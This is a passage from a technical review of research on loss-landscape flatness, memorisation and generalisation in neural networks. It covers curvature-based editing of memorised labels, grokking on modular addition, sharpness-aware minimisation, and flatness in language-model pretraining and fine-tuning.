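| Wrong labels reproduced | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| True labels given for those images | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

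This experiment is easier to interpret than the one on language models, because a network can learn randomly assigned labels only by memorising them. After the edit, the classifier also gave the true labels for most of the images with random labels, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. It must therefore have had a general way of recognising them, which the memorised labels had overridden.

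### Exact curvature in smaller networks

K-FAC is an approximation, so its errors could have affected these results. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, avoided this problem by using networks small enough for them to compute each layer's Fisher information exactly. They trained two versions of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. One version's training data also included 500 images of random noise with random labels, and the other's had 10% of the photographs mislabelled. Both versions fitted their training data perfectly.

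Bernstein and colleagues then deleted all but the steepest directions in a single layer. When they kept about 45 directions in the first layer of the network trained on noise images, accuracy was close to its maximum on photographs but below 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so no cut-off separated the two. They think the network's internal features for the two kinds of image had merged by that layer.

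For wrong labels, the result also depended on which images were used to compute the Fisher information. In the first layer, the steepest directions favoured correct labels whether or not the calculation included mislabelled images. In a convolutional layer near the end of the network, the separation was clear with only correctly labelled images and weaker with the full training set. With all the layers combined, the separation disappeared unless the mislabelled images were left out.

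Average curvature alone can identify memorised answers only to a limited extent. The clearest separation between memorised answers and others required knowing in advance which labels were wrong. The steepest directions for one set of images may not be the steepest for another, so whether a direction is shared or private depends on the data used.

Bernstein and colleagues also measured how many examples contributed to each direction's curvature. If example i of n contributes cᵢ, the participation ratio is (Σcᵢ)²/(nΣcᵢ²). It equals 1 when all examples contribute equally and 1/n when only one contributes. In the first layer of the network trained on noise images, this ratio fell about tenfold from the steepest directions to the flattest. Photographs contributed most of the curvature in the steep directions and noise images contributed most in the flat ones, as the account based on private directions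 predicts.

The network with wrong labels fit that account less well, because mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportions at every level of curvature. This may be because a mislabelled photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the first layer has to detect the same edges and colours in it as in any other photograph of a cat.

Bernstein and colleagues also computed the Fisher information for one image at a time and deleted up to nine of its steepest directions. With ten classes, a single image has at most nine directions with any curvature, because the ten probabilities must add up to 1. Noise images lost their labels more often than photographs did, and mislabelled photographs lost theirs more often than correctly labelled ones. The mislabelled photographs switched to their true labels more often than they kept the wrong ones.

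Removing nine directions chosen for one noise image reduced accuracy on the noise images as a group from 100% to 75.6% on average, while accuracy on the training photographs stayed at 100%. The noise images therefore shared directions, even though no general rule linked them to their labels. In the other network, removing nine directions chosen for one mislabelled photograph left 99.8% of the wrong labels in place, so the memorised labels depended much less on shared directions.

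### Recovering a rule from a network that memorised

Deleting flat directions can also restore an ability that a network lost through overtraining. Bernstein and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences of 20 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of five numbers and y is a weighted sum of them. The coefficients of the sum stay the same within a sequence. Any five independent pairs determine these coefficients, so a network can predict the last y by working them out from the earlier pairs. This is called in-context learning because the network gets the rule from its input.

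Training used a limited set of weighted sums. The network first improved on sums it had never seen, then got worse at them as it memorised the training set. Bernstein and colleagues deleted the flattest directions from the MLP in the second of the network's three blocks. Performance fell on the memorised sums but improved on new ones, closing about half the gap to the network's best performance earlier in training. The same edit to any other part of the network worsened performance on both memorised and new sums.

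This experiment used no wrong labels or random images, so it broadens the support for the idea that memorised content lies in flatter directions. Only one component benefited, so the general method and the memorised sums must have shared much of the rest of the network.

A linear model shows why such deletion can help. In it, each example has r useful features and d "barcode" features, which are random numbers that contain no information about the right answer. When some training labels are wrong, least-squares fitting uses the barcodes to help match the errors. If V is the total variance of the label noise and there are n examples, deleting the fitted barcode weights reduces the expected squared error on new data by

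V × d / (n − r − d − 1).

With 1,000 examples, ten useful features, 100 barcode features and a noise variance of 1, the reduction is 100/889, or about 0.11. This assumes that we can tell the useful features from the barcodes. If the barcode features have variance 1, a useful feature needs a variance above 1 + √(d/(n − r)), or about 1.32 here, to stand out. Below that, the flattest directions mix noise with weak but useful information, and deleting them removes some of both. This could explain why an edit that removes memorised text also removes some facts and calculations.

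### Rules that fail and facts that survive

These experiments do not directly measure how well memorised answers tolerate small weight changes. Deleting a component changes its coefficient from Cᵢⱼ to zero, which raises the average loss by about ½Cᵢⱼ²λᵢμⱼ if the quadratic approximation still holds. Adding random noise with standard deviation s to the weights raises the loss by an expected ½s²λᵢμⱼ through the same component. If the curvature λᵢμⱼ is 0.01 and the coefficient is 2, deletion raises the loss by 0.02, while noise with s = 0.05 raises it by 0.0000125, or 1,600 times less. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that their deletions are large changes, although the Fisher information describes only small ones.

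Deletion also targets only flat directions, while random noise disturbs flat and steep directions equally. An ability that depends mainly on steep directions would therefore survive deletion but could still be fragile under noise.

Arithmetic is the clearest sign that the edit doesn't simply separate memory from rules. Addition follows a rule, yet the edit damaged it more than it damaged factual recall. One explanation comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), which traced arithmetic in language models to a small set of neurons, each responding to a particular pattern of inputs, and concluded that the models combine many memorised rules of thumb. If so, arithmetic is partway between a general rule and a lookup table, and its fragility fits the original claim better.

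Merullo and colleagues do not rule out the alternative explanation that arithmetic uses a precise general mechanism that few other tasks need. Its directions would then be flat on average because little of the training text involves calculation. Arithmetic is also fragile under other kinds of damage. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing whole layers from language models caused mistakes in simple sums, even when the test checked only the first token of the answer.

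The edit seemed to harm recall of rare facts more than common ones. Merullo and colleagues found that it barely affected accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city. Accuracy on the least common relations fell much further, by 78% of its original level for the chief executives of companies. Both kinds of fact are memorised, so the difference suggests that the effect of disturbing a direction in the weights depends on how much of the data relies on it. The frequency ranking was approximate, because it came from an earlier OLMo model trained on different text.

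Other kinds of damage do not produce the same pattern. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) tested pruning, which removes weights or layers, and quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits. On the PopQA question set, facts about popular subjects usually lost a larger share of their original accuracy than facts about obscure ones, though this tendency was weaker on a second question set. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that after heavy quantisation, small language models can still write rare words they can no longer define, but that larger models were more robust.

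These results are compatible with those of Merullo and colleagues, because compression does not specifically affect the flattest directions. Rare facts seem to be especially vulnerable when the damage is concentrated in those directions, but not when it is spread more widely.

### What a direct noise test would need

A direct test would add the same random noise to a model's weights and measure the rise in loss separately for memorised answers and for answers the model computes with a rule. If the noise has standard deviation s, the expected rise for an example x is about (s²/2) × Tr(Hₓ), where Hₓ is the Hessian of the loss on that example. If the average trace were 400 for memorised answers and 100 for computed ones, noise with s = 0.01 would raise their losses by about 0.02 and 0.005. The Hessian of the average loss cannot show this difference because it combines the two groups.

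The memorised answers and the others would need to start with the same loss, because confidence alone lowers curvature and models are often very confident about text they can recite. The test should also measure loss per token, so that longer answers do not look more fragile. Rescaling can make some layers more sensitive than others, so the test should be repeated with noise proportional to the size of the weights.

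The closest published experiment rounded the weights instead of adding random noise. Sasi (2026), in *Bits and Memories*, quantised three models from Pythia, a family of open language models with public lists of the passages they have memorised. Each model saw the first 32 tokens of a memorised passage and had to reproduce the next 32 exactly. Sasi compared the success rate with perplexity on a sample of text like the training data. The table shows the effect of one common four-bit format.

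| Model size | Exact recall before | Exact recall after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights | 75.6% | 29.4% | 12.27 | 17.33 |
| 410 million weights | 83.4% | 22.8% | 8.88 | 15.35 |
| 1 billion weights | 83.0% | 59.6% | 7.58 | 7.90 |

Sasi concludes that rounding erases memorised text faster than it damages general ability. A second, unrelated rounding method gave similar results. In the largest model, recall fell to 72% of its original level while perplexity rose by only about 4%.

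But recall in this test requires 32 correct tokens in a row, while perplexity is an average per token. If the 28% loss of recall came from equal and independent losses at each token, each loss would be only about 1%. A 4% rise in perplexity means that the typical probability the model gives to the next token fell by about 4%. On that scale the memorised text was more robust, but this comparison is also unfair, because a model can become much less certain of a token and still rank it first. Measuring the loss on the memorised passages would show whether they are more fragile than ordinary text in these models, although ordinary text would still be a poor substitute for answers computed by a rule.

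Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, added random noise to the activations leaving a model's first layer, rather than to the weights. They tested models from six families, with noise of up to half the activations' typical size. Later layers partly corrected the disturbance, but less so for memorised passages than for others. However, the model got none of the next 32 tokens right in those other passages, so the study compared text the model could recite with text it could not predict.

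## Does flatness make a network switch from memorising to generalising?

In grokking, a network memorises its training data and only later generalises. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. It suits this question because the architecture and training data stay the same throughout, and the training loss is already close to zero before accuracy on new examples begins to rise. Researchers can therefore record how sharpness changes around the switch, or push a network towards flatter or sharper minima and see whether it still generalises.

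Flatness could be necessary for the switch, in which case no network would generalise while it stayed sharp. It could be sufficient, so that making a network flat would make it generalise. Or it could only speed up a switch that something else causes.

### Addition as rotation

The usual task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. With p = 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113² = 12,769 ordered pairs, and the network trains on only some of them.

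A network could store each training answer separately. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what small transformers do instead once they generalise:

1. The network turns each number a into an angle ωa, stored as its sine and cosine. Here ω = 2πk/p, and the network uses a few different whole numbers k.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs to get those of ω(a + b). Adding numbers becomes adding rotations, and going past a full circle takes care of the remainder.
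3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(ω(a + b − c)) and adds up the results for the different values of k.

The right answer scores 1 for every k. With k = 1 alone, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. Adding k = 40 lowers that answer's total to 0.39, while the right answer's total is 2. An answer that is off by three still totals 1.91, but a few more values of k separate the right answer from all the others. The circuit is relational because it uses the same weights for every pair.

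Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit grows gradually while accuracy on new pairs is still poor, and that the network later removes its memorised answers. The switch looks sudden only when judged by accuracy on new pairs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have demonstrated this way of tracking a hidden mechanism most completely in grokking.

### Small weights as the cause

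Varma and colleagues explain the switch without appealing to flatness, by comparing how large the weights must be for each solution. A network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Once the network gets all the training answers right, the loss can still fall if the right answers' logits grow, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay opposes this growth by adding a penalty of (α/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where α sets the penalty's strength.

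A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. A network may learn an inefficient memorising circuit quickly and an efficient general one slowly. Training can then lower the total loss, including the penalty on weight norm, by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one, so accuracy on new examples rises late.

Memorising should become less efficient as the training set grows, because there is more to store, while the general circuit does not have to change. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough data that they relied almost entirely on the trigonometric circuit. The memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits when they had more data, but the generalising networks did not.

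There should therefore be a critical training set size below which memorising requires a smaller weight norm than generalising. In the earlier two-layer example with 30 signs, an efficient memoriser would have a smaller norm than the rule network if there were fewer than about a dozen training lists. The strength of weight decay should not affect the critical size, because it multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor.

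This led Varma and colleagues to predict "ungrokking", a return from generalising to memorising. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on only a subset. The networks ungrokked if the subset was small enough, and their final accuracy was almost the same at every strength of weight decay. Near the critical size, some networks settled on partial generalisation. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly ended this way.

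The critical size is less definite than the theory suggests. Networks that had already generalised kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, but a network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach that level. Flatness could also explain ungrokking. In earlier experiments, Fan and colleagues found that a network trained on little data sits at a flatter minimum than one trained on more.

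Varma and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap: networks sometimes grok without weight decay, although more slowly. They suspect that gradient descent itself is similarly biased towards efficient circuits. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also emphasise the weight norm. They found that training loss stays low once the weights are large enough, while test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data first and generalise only after its weights have shrunk. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark used this effect to produce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic.

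### Conflicting records of the switch

Han and colleagues tracked relative flatness in the last layer of a two-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic. This measure scales the curvature of the loss by the size of the network's weights, and higher values mean a sharper minimum. It stayed high while the network memorised and dropped steeply at about the time generalisation began. Neural collapse, in which a network's features for all examples of a class bunch together, started earlier, during memorisation. Generalisation also did not depend on neural collapse in a ResNet trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which generalised just as well when Han and colleagues prevented the bunching.

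Fan and colleagues found the opposite trend in a network with one hidden layer, which learned addition modulo 97 from a third of the pairs. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs (passes through the training set), training loss hardly changed, but accuracy on new pairs rose greatly. The volume of the low-loss region shrank steadily, even while accuracy wasn't changing, so by this measure the network moved from a flat minimum to a sharp one. Fan and colleagues suggest that the final network is simple even though its minimum isn't flat, and cite evidence that networks become more compressible as they switch from memorising to generalising.

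Cullen and colleagues found that whether a generalising network looks flatter by its Hessian trace can depend on when in training one measures it. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53 with 100 random seeds, and estimated the trace and the learning coefficient λ, singular learning theory's measure of complexity. Both rose to a peak before the switch and fell as the networks began to generalise. After accuracy levelled off, λ kept falling but the trace rose again. The networks were trained with squared error, which does not keep decreasing as logits grow, so growing confidence cannot explain the fall in either measure.

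The estimates of λ use only training data, yet they closely followed the loss on new data. Cullen and colleagues' theoretical explanation for this is less convincing. For networks like theirs, with 1,024 hidden units, their formulas put λ between about 2,800 and 27,100 for a memorising solution and at about 80,900 for a typical generalising one, although the generalising solution should have the lower λ. Its value would fall below the top of the memorising range only if fewer than about a third of the units computed something distinct. The formulas are also hard to compare, because the one for memorising treats the first layer's weights as fixed.

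An earlier experiment gives clearer evidence that λ distinguishes the two solutions. In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) compared networks that had learned modular addition with networks that had memorised a random table of answers. λ grew in proportion to p in the networks that had learned addition, but roughly with p² in those that had memorised the table, as did the number of answers to store. The estimates of λ hardly depended on how many separate trigonometric circuits a network had learned.

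### Forcing networks to stay sharp

These records show only that some measures change at the same time as generalisation. To test for a cause, Han and colleagues rewarded sharpness during training by subtracting a multiple of relative flatness from the loss. They trained a ResNet, a vision transformer learning to classify photographs into 100 classes, and two small language models, TinyBERT and DistilGPT2, learning to rate the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. All four fitted their training data but did worse on new data.

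The size of this effect is hard to interpret, because relative flatness depends on confidence. For the last layer of a classifier, Han and colleagues computed it as the average over examples of

‖W‖² × ‖φ‖² × (1 − Σpᵢ²),

where W is the layer's weights, φ is the features entering it, and the pᵢ are the probabilities of the classes. The last factor is 0 when the network is certain and reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/k, when it gives all k classes the same probability. To keep training stable, they fixed the length of φ at 1 and capped the length of W. This puts a ceiling on the measure, equal to the cap squared times 1 − 1/k.

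| Model | Ceiling | Value with sharpness rewarded | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, sharpness rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 2,250 | 2,210 | 78% | 60% |
| Vision transformer | 22,275 | 22,213 | 43% | 38% |
| TinyBERT | 720 | over 700 | 44% | 38% |
| DistilGPT2 | 720 | over 600 | 45% | 37% |

Values this close to the ceiling require nearly even probabilities. Han and colleagues softened the probabilities when computing the reward. In the ResNet, the values imply that the correct class typically got a probability of only about 0.22 after softening, or about 0.42 before it. A probability of 0.42 corresponds to a training loss of 0.87, whereas the normally trained ResNet had a loss near zero. The sharp networks therefore classified their training examples correctly but with low confidence, so this is not a matched-loss comparison. Preventing a network from becoming confident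 might harm generalisation for reasons unrelated to flatness.

When Han and colleagues stopped rewarding sharpness partway through training, relative flatness fell and accuracy rose to its normal level. This resembles grokking, but they changed other things at the same time. For the ResNet, they raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, gradually lowered it again, and added weight decay. Any of these changes could have contributed to the recovery.

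Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness is "potentially necessary" for generalisation, but one of their runs is evidence against strict necessity. With a reward ten times weaker, the ResNet's relative flatness stayed high, yet its accuracy was only slightly below 78%. They also note that encouraging flatness does not improve generalisation much.

### Flat networks that still memorise

To test whether flatness is enough to make a network switch from memorising to generalising, Harwani trained transformers with one or two layers on addition modulo 97 and 113, using 30% of the pairs. Each run used weight decay, SAM, both or neither. SAM's radius, the distance it moves the weights before computing the gradient, took nine values from 0.01 to 1.25. A run counted as generalising if it reached 99% accuracy on both training and new pairs.

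None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, although they ended at by far the flattest minima. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalised. None of the 20 runs without either method did. The table gives averages for one-layer networks on addition modulo 113. In the two middle columns, higher values mean sharper minima.

| Training method | Relative flatness | Top eigenvalue | Accuracy on new pairs |
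|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48 | 0.0021 | 31% |
| Weight decay | 9.2 | 0.055 | 100% |
| SAM, radius 0.01 | 8.8 | 0.00067 | 31% |
| SAM, radius 1.25 | 0.11 | 0.000013 | 42% |
| SAM, radius 1, and weight decay | 2,072 | 1.27 | 99.9% |

The top two rows show how the choice of measure contributes to the dispute. The networks trained with neither method have a top eigenvalue about 26 times lower than those trained with weight decay, so they look flatter by that measure, but they look about five times sharper by relative flatness, as Han and colleagues would expect. Several of these averages have standard deviations as large as the averages themselves, so small differences mean little.

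The two middle rows are harder to reconcile with the idea that flatness is enough. At a radius of 0.01, SAM brought relative flatness down to the level reached with weight decay, but the networks still didn't generalise. At 1.25 they were far flatter by either measure. The bottom row is evidence that flatness isn't necessary, since those networks generalised almost perfectly despite being much sharper than the memorising ones by both measures. Two-layer networks trained with weight decay alone were also sharper by both measures than those trained with neither method. However, their final accuracy averaged only 82% to 88%, so some may have been unstable when Harwani measured them.

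Harwani objects that relative flatness can change greatly while the classifier's predicted classes stay the same. Suppose there are ten classes and the correct one's logit is 8 above the others. Doubling the last layer's weights multiplies ‖W‖² by 4, but it also makes the network more confident, which reduces 1 − Σpᵢ² from 0.006 to 0.000002. Relative flatness therefore drops about 740-fold. Higher confidence also lowers the top eigenvalue. Without weight decay, little stops the logits from growing, so some of the extreme flatness of the SAM runs may come from extreme confidence.

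Such confidence could also have stopped Harwani's SAM runs from generalising. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that networks without weight decay sometimes begin to grok and then abruptly stop because of rounding errors. When the right answer's logit is far enough above the rest, the computer rounds that answer's probability to exactly 1, and the example no longer contributes to training. Harwani's experiments do not rule this out, so the SAM runs' failure to generalise may be weaker evidence about flatness than it seems.

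The networks in the failed runs had still partly learned something general, since their accuracy on new pairs was 31%, far above the 1% or so that guessing would give. SAM usually raised this accuracy a little in one-layer networks, but tended to lower it in two-layer networks on addition modulo 97.

Weight decay clearly triggered the switch in these experiments, but a small norm may not be the whole reason. Harwani reports the top eigenvalues both unscaled and scaled by the squared norm, and the ratio of the two gives a rough estimate of the squared norm. In two-layer networks, this estimate is several times smaller with weight decay than without it. In one-layer networks on addition modulo 113, it is about 4,400 with weight decay and 4,700 without. Harwani also cites work with another training method in which generalising networks had much larger norms, and does not claim that one threshold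 applies to every method.

### SAM as an accelerator

Adding SAM to weight decay often made networks generalise sooner. The effect was largest in one-layer networks on addition modulo 97, where the average time to generalise fell from 11,169 epochs to 2,798 at a radius of 1. Larger radii helped less. In two-layer networks the speed-up was at most about twofold, and at one setting SAM slightly delayed generalisation. Because each SAM step takes about twice the computation, a fourfold speed-up in epochs only halves the total computation, and a twofold speed-up leaves it about the same.

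This speed-up did not require a flatter final network. In the one-layer networks on addition modulo 113, adding SAM at a radius of 1 cut the number of epochs by a factor of about 3.4 but raised the top eigenvalue at the end of training from 0.055 to 1.27. In two-layer networks, SAM made the final minimum much flatter, but the speed-up was smaller. Sharpness at the moment of the switch may have differed from these final values.

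Harwani reports similar speed-ups on photographs, handwritten digits and film reviews, where it is harder to isolate what causes generalisation. The thresholds for success were sometimes low. On one set of film reviews, a network needed only 54% accuracy in classifying reviews as positive or negative.

The proposed mechanism is that SAM makes some memorising solutions unstable. As in the earlier learning-rate experiments, gradient descent can settle only where the curvature h is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. SAM computes its gradient a little further up the slope, which has nearly the same effect as raising the curvature to h(1 + γh), where γ grows with SAM's radius. If η and γ are both 0.1, gradient descent is stable up to a curvature of 20, but SAM only up to 10, because 10 × (1 + 0.1 × 10) = 20. Gradient descent could therefore settle in a memorising solution with a curvature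 between 10 and 20, but SAM could not.

Harwani proves that the two-layer memoriser with one neuron per example passes through such a range as its scale r shrinks. Each example's private direction has curvature (r² + (d + 1)/r²)/n, where d is the number of signs and n is the number of examples, and this curvature grows as r becomes small. On this account, weight decay first shrinks the memoriser into the unstable range, and SAM then dislodges it sooner than gradient descent would, whereas SAM alone fails because nothing shrinks the weights.

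Whether weight decay can bring the memoriser into that range depends on the problem. As r shrinks, the incoming weights get smaller but the outgoing ones get larger, so the total norm eventually rises again. With ten signs and 200 examples, the curvature reaches 10 only when r is about 0.074, where the squared norm is about 36,500. This memoriser's smallest squared norm is about 3,800, at a curvature of 0.5, where the memoriser is stable under both methods. With 30 signs and 60 examples, the memoriser with the smallest norm has a curvature of about 15, which is inside the range. The rule network with the smallest norm has a top eigenvalue of roughly 3, so SAM would dislodge the memorised answers and leave the rule in place.

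## Among models with the same pretraining loss, do the flatter ones transfer better?

In the few experiments that compare language models at the same pretraining loss, the flatter ones mostly transferred better, but none of these experiments changed flatness alone. If flatness improves large language models, the improvement has to appear on other tasks because, unlike a memorising network in grokking, these models have almost the same loss on new examples of the training task as on the training data.

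Two models can predict text equally well and still differ in how well they transfer. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model has a loss above zero. For example, if the next word is equally likely to be "cat" or "dog", a perfect model gives each a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69. Any model that reaches the lowest possible average loss must give the correct probabilities throughout, so all such models make identical predictions. Their internal features can still differ, and transfer depends on those features.

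### Text with a known lowest loss

The lowest possible loss for real text is unknown, so Liu and colleagues generated three sets of artificial text. The first came from a probabilistic grammar, which builds each sentence as a tree of symbols by applying rules at random. The second came from a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes at random from word to word and determines how likely each word is. They sampled the third from OPT, an existing language model. Because they could calculate the true probabilities of a missing word in each set, they knew the lowest possible loss was 3.196 for the grammar, 3.758 for the hidden Markov model and 1.865 for OPT's text.

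The models learned to fill in missing words. Liu and colleagues usually measured transfer by training a simple classifier on the models' features. For the grammar, tasks A, B and C were to identify the symbol at different positions in a sentence's tree. For the hidden Markov model, the task was to identify a hidden state.

In both cases, Liu and colleagues drew the test sentences from the same source as the pretraining text. The tests therefore measure how easily a classifier can read hidden structure from the features, not how well a model performs on unfamiliar text.

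### Equal loss, unequal transfer

The clearest contrast is between two transformers with 235 million weights each. One was trained normally with AdamW, the standard training algorithm for language models. The other was trained with an additional adversarial objective designed to worsen transfer without changing the pretraining loss.

| Model of grammar text | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B | Task C | Hessian trace |
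|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% | 55.7% | 8.0 |
| Adversarial | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% | 50.2% | 19.3 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% | – | – |

The adversarial model was sharper and did worse on all three tasks. But its extra objective damaged the features directly, so accuracy would probably have fallen even if the trace had not changed, and the sharper minimum may be a side effect.

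The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose features are the correct probabilities for every word. It has a perfect pretraining loss but the worst transfer of the three, so predicting the right probabilities is not enough for good transfer. But it provides no evidence about flatness, because Liu and colleagues never built it as a network with weights, so it has no trace to measure.

When training continued after the loss had levelled off, the trace kept falling and accuracy kept rising. In a model of the grammar text, the trace fell from 22.8 to 7.8 over the recorded part of training, and accuracy on task C improved by 1.6 percentage points. In a model of the hidden Markov text, the trace fell from 3.8 to 1.3 and accuracy improved by 4.0 points. Anything else that changed during those extra steps could also explain the gains.

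The same pattern appeared on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. A million more steps lowered the trace from 14.4 to 13.7 and raised accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews by 1.25 points. But models of real text had typically not reached their lowest possible loss, so a still-falling loss may explain part of this.

Larger models were also flatter. As the models grew from 9 million to 950 million weights, the loss on the grammar text barely changed, but the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy on task B rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. Liu and colleagues point out that the largest network could have computed exactly what the smallest one did by copying the smaller network's neurons. Training produced a different solution, so something in the training process must have favoured it.

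However, a larger model also usually gives the classifier more features, which could raise accuracy by itself. The traces also don't track accuracy well across the two comparisons. The normal model with 235 million weights had a trace of 8.0 and scored 49.2% on task B, while the one with 950 million weights was sharper, at 12.6, and scored 50.5%. These traces may not be strictly comparable, because copying neurons in a transformer preserves the trace for most weights but not all.

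Differences in model size can make flatness look like a better predictor of transfer than it is. In a later study, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) measured the trace per weight in nine open language models of different sizes. It had a rank correlation of −0.90 with quality on four business tasks, but it also had a correlation of −0.95 with the number of weights. After they allowed for size, the correlation with quality was only about −0.15. They did not match these models for loss.

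In one comparison on real text, Liu and colleagues also held size fixed. They trained a model with 330 million weights on BookCorpus, a collection of novels, with and without weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Both versions had a loss of 1.85 on new text. Without the two techniques, the trace rose from 24.6 to 34.9, and accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 62.9% to 60.2%. Training with SAM instead of the two techniques recovered most of the lost accuracy.

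In this case a generalisation gap remained, and it grew to 0.13 without dropout and weight decay, so the model trained without them had begun to overfit its training text. Its poorer transfer could come from memorisation that did not show up in the loss on new text, which would fit the idea of a shared circuit, or from some other effect of removing the two techniques.

### Why SGD drifts towards a lower trace

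Liu and colleagues propose that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, is why models become flatter after the loss stops falling. When a network fits every training label perfectly, the gradients on individual examples shrink to almost nothing. With text, however, unpredictable words keep producing gradients even when the model's probabilities are right, so SGD keeps moving the weights around the bottom of the loss valley.

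The strength of the noise depends on the curvature. Suppose a model has one weight w and predicts that a coin will land heads with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The gradient of the loss is p − 1 after heads and p after tails. If p is correct, the gradient averages zero and its variance is p(1 − p). The curvature of the average loss is also p(1 − p), so with p = 0.9 both are 0.09. In general, when a model's probabilities are exactly right, the covariance matrix of the gradient noise equals the Hessian.

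A steep direction therefore has noisier gradients, but it also pulls the weights back to the valley floor more strongly. The two effects cancel. With a small learning rate η and one example per step, the jitter has a variance of about η/2 in every curved direction. Putting this variance into the earlier formula for random noise gives

average rise in loss ≈ (η/4) × Tr(H).

This penalty is smaller where the valley is flatter, so on average the gradients push the weights along the floor towards a lower trace. Each step moves them by about η²/4 times the slope of the trace. Liu and colleagues prove that this becomes exact in the limit of small learning rates, where K/η² steps of SGD move the weights as far as a smooth descent of Tr(H)/4 along the valley floor would in time K.

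The drift can be very slow. With a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time takes 10,000 steps. Averaging each gradient over B examples divides the speed by B, so at the batch size of 4,096 that Liu and colleagues used in their 2022 experiments, the same drift would take about 41 million steps at that learning rate. Larger batches usually allow a higher learning rate, which makes up some of the difference.

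The theorem assumes that the solutions with the lowest loss form a smooth, connected surface and that training starts on it. It covers SGD, but most of the models in the experiments were trained with AdamW. It does not establish whether a lower trace improves transfer. Liu and colleagues prove that only for their small bracket-matching network.

### When gradient noise leads to a sharper minimum

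Under other conditions, SGD drifts the opposite way. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) studies deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, trained on noisy labels with squared error as the loss. Earlier work had found that SGD with a small learning rate η acts as if it were minimising the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the gradient. Among solutions with equal loss, it should therefore end where the gradient noise is weakest, which need not be where the loss is flattest.

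A network with two inputs, two outputs and two layers shows the difference. Its task is to copy each input to the matching output. Each input passes through a weight of 1/v in the first layer and v in the second, so their product is 1, and all other weights are zero. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the trace is

2(v₁² + v₂²) + 2(1/v₁² + 1/v₂²).

The trace is lowest, at 8, when v₁ and v₂ are both 1. Now suppose the label noise has standard deviation 1 on the first output and 10 on the second. The average squared gradient is

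2(v₁² + 100v₂²) + 101(1/v₁² + 1/v₂²).

This is lowest when v₁² is about 7.1 and v₂² is about 0.71. A small v₂ limits how much of the second output's noise reaches the first layer. But the trace there is 18.7, more than twice its minimum.

Xu and colleagues solve the model for any depth. They prove that SGD tends toward the flattest solution only if the noise is equally strong on every output. As the noise becomes more uneven, the solution can become arbitrarily sharp. When they switched a linear network from SGD to gradient descent on the full data set, the sharpening stopped, as the theory predicts.

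The two theories give the same penalty for language models whose predicted probabilities are exactly right. The covariance of the gradient noise then equals the Hessian, so one theory's penalty, η/4 times the average squared gradient, equals the other's, η/4 times the trace of the Hessian. The penalties differ under squared error because the curvature no longer depends on how noisy each label is.

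Xu and colleagues suggest that language models may sharpen because some words, such as "the", are much easier to predict than others. According to the theorem by Liu and colleagues, uneven predictability would not have this effect in a model with correct probabilities, but it could in a model that still makes systematic errors, as real models do.

Xu and colleagues also found sharper minima under uneven noise in small transformers and other networks, including some trained with the same kind of loss as language models. That result is harder to interpret because they compared tasks with different noise, and with this loss the noise itself changes how sharp the best solutions are. The theory also covers only small learning rates, and they note that larger ones might suppress the sharpening.

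### Flatness after fine-tuning

O'Neill and colleagues at the company Baseten looked for the same link in models after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two open language models with 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four customers' tasks. They varied the learning rate and batch size, and trained either all the weights or only a small set of added ones. This produced 224 models. They estimated each model's trace from its Fisher information, using 64 sampled gradients.

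Flatness added little to loss as a predictor of performance on the task a model had trained for. Within each of four groups of models that shared a starting point, task and type of fine-tuning, lower loss correlated with better performance, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. The trace predicted performance less well, and in one group the sharper models tended to perform better.

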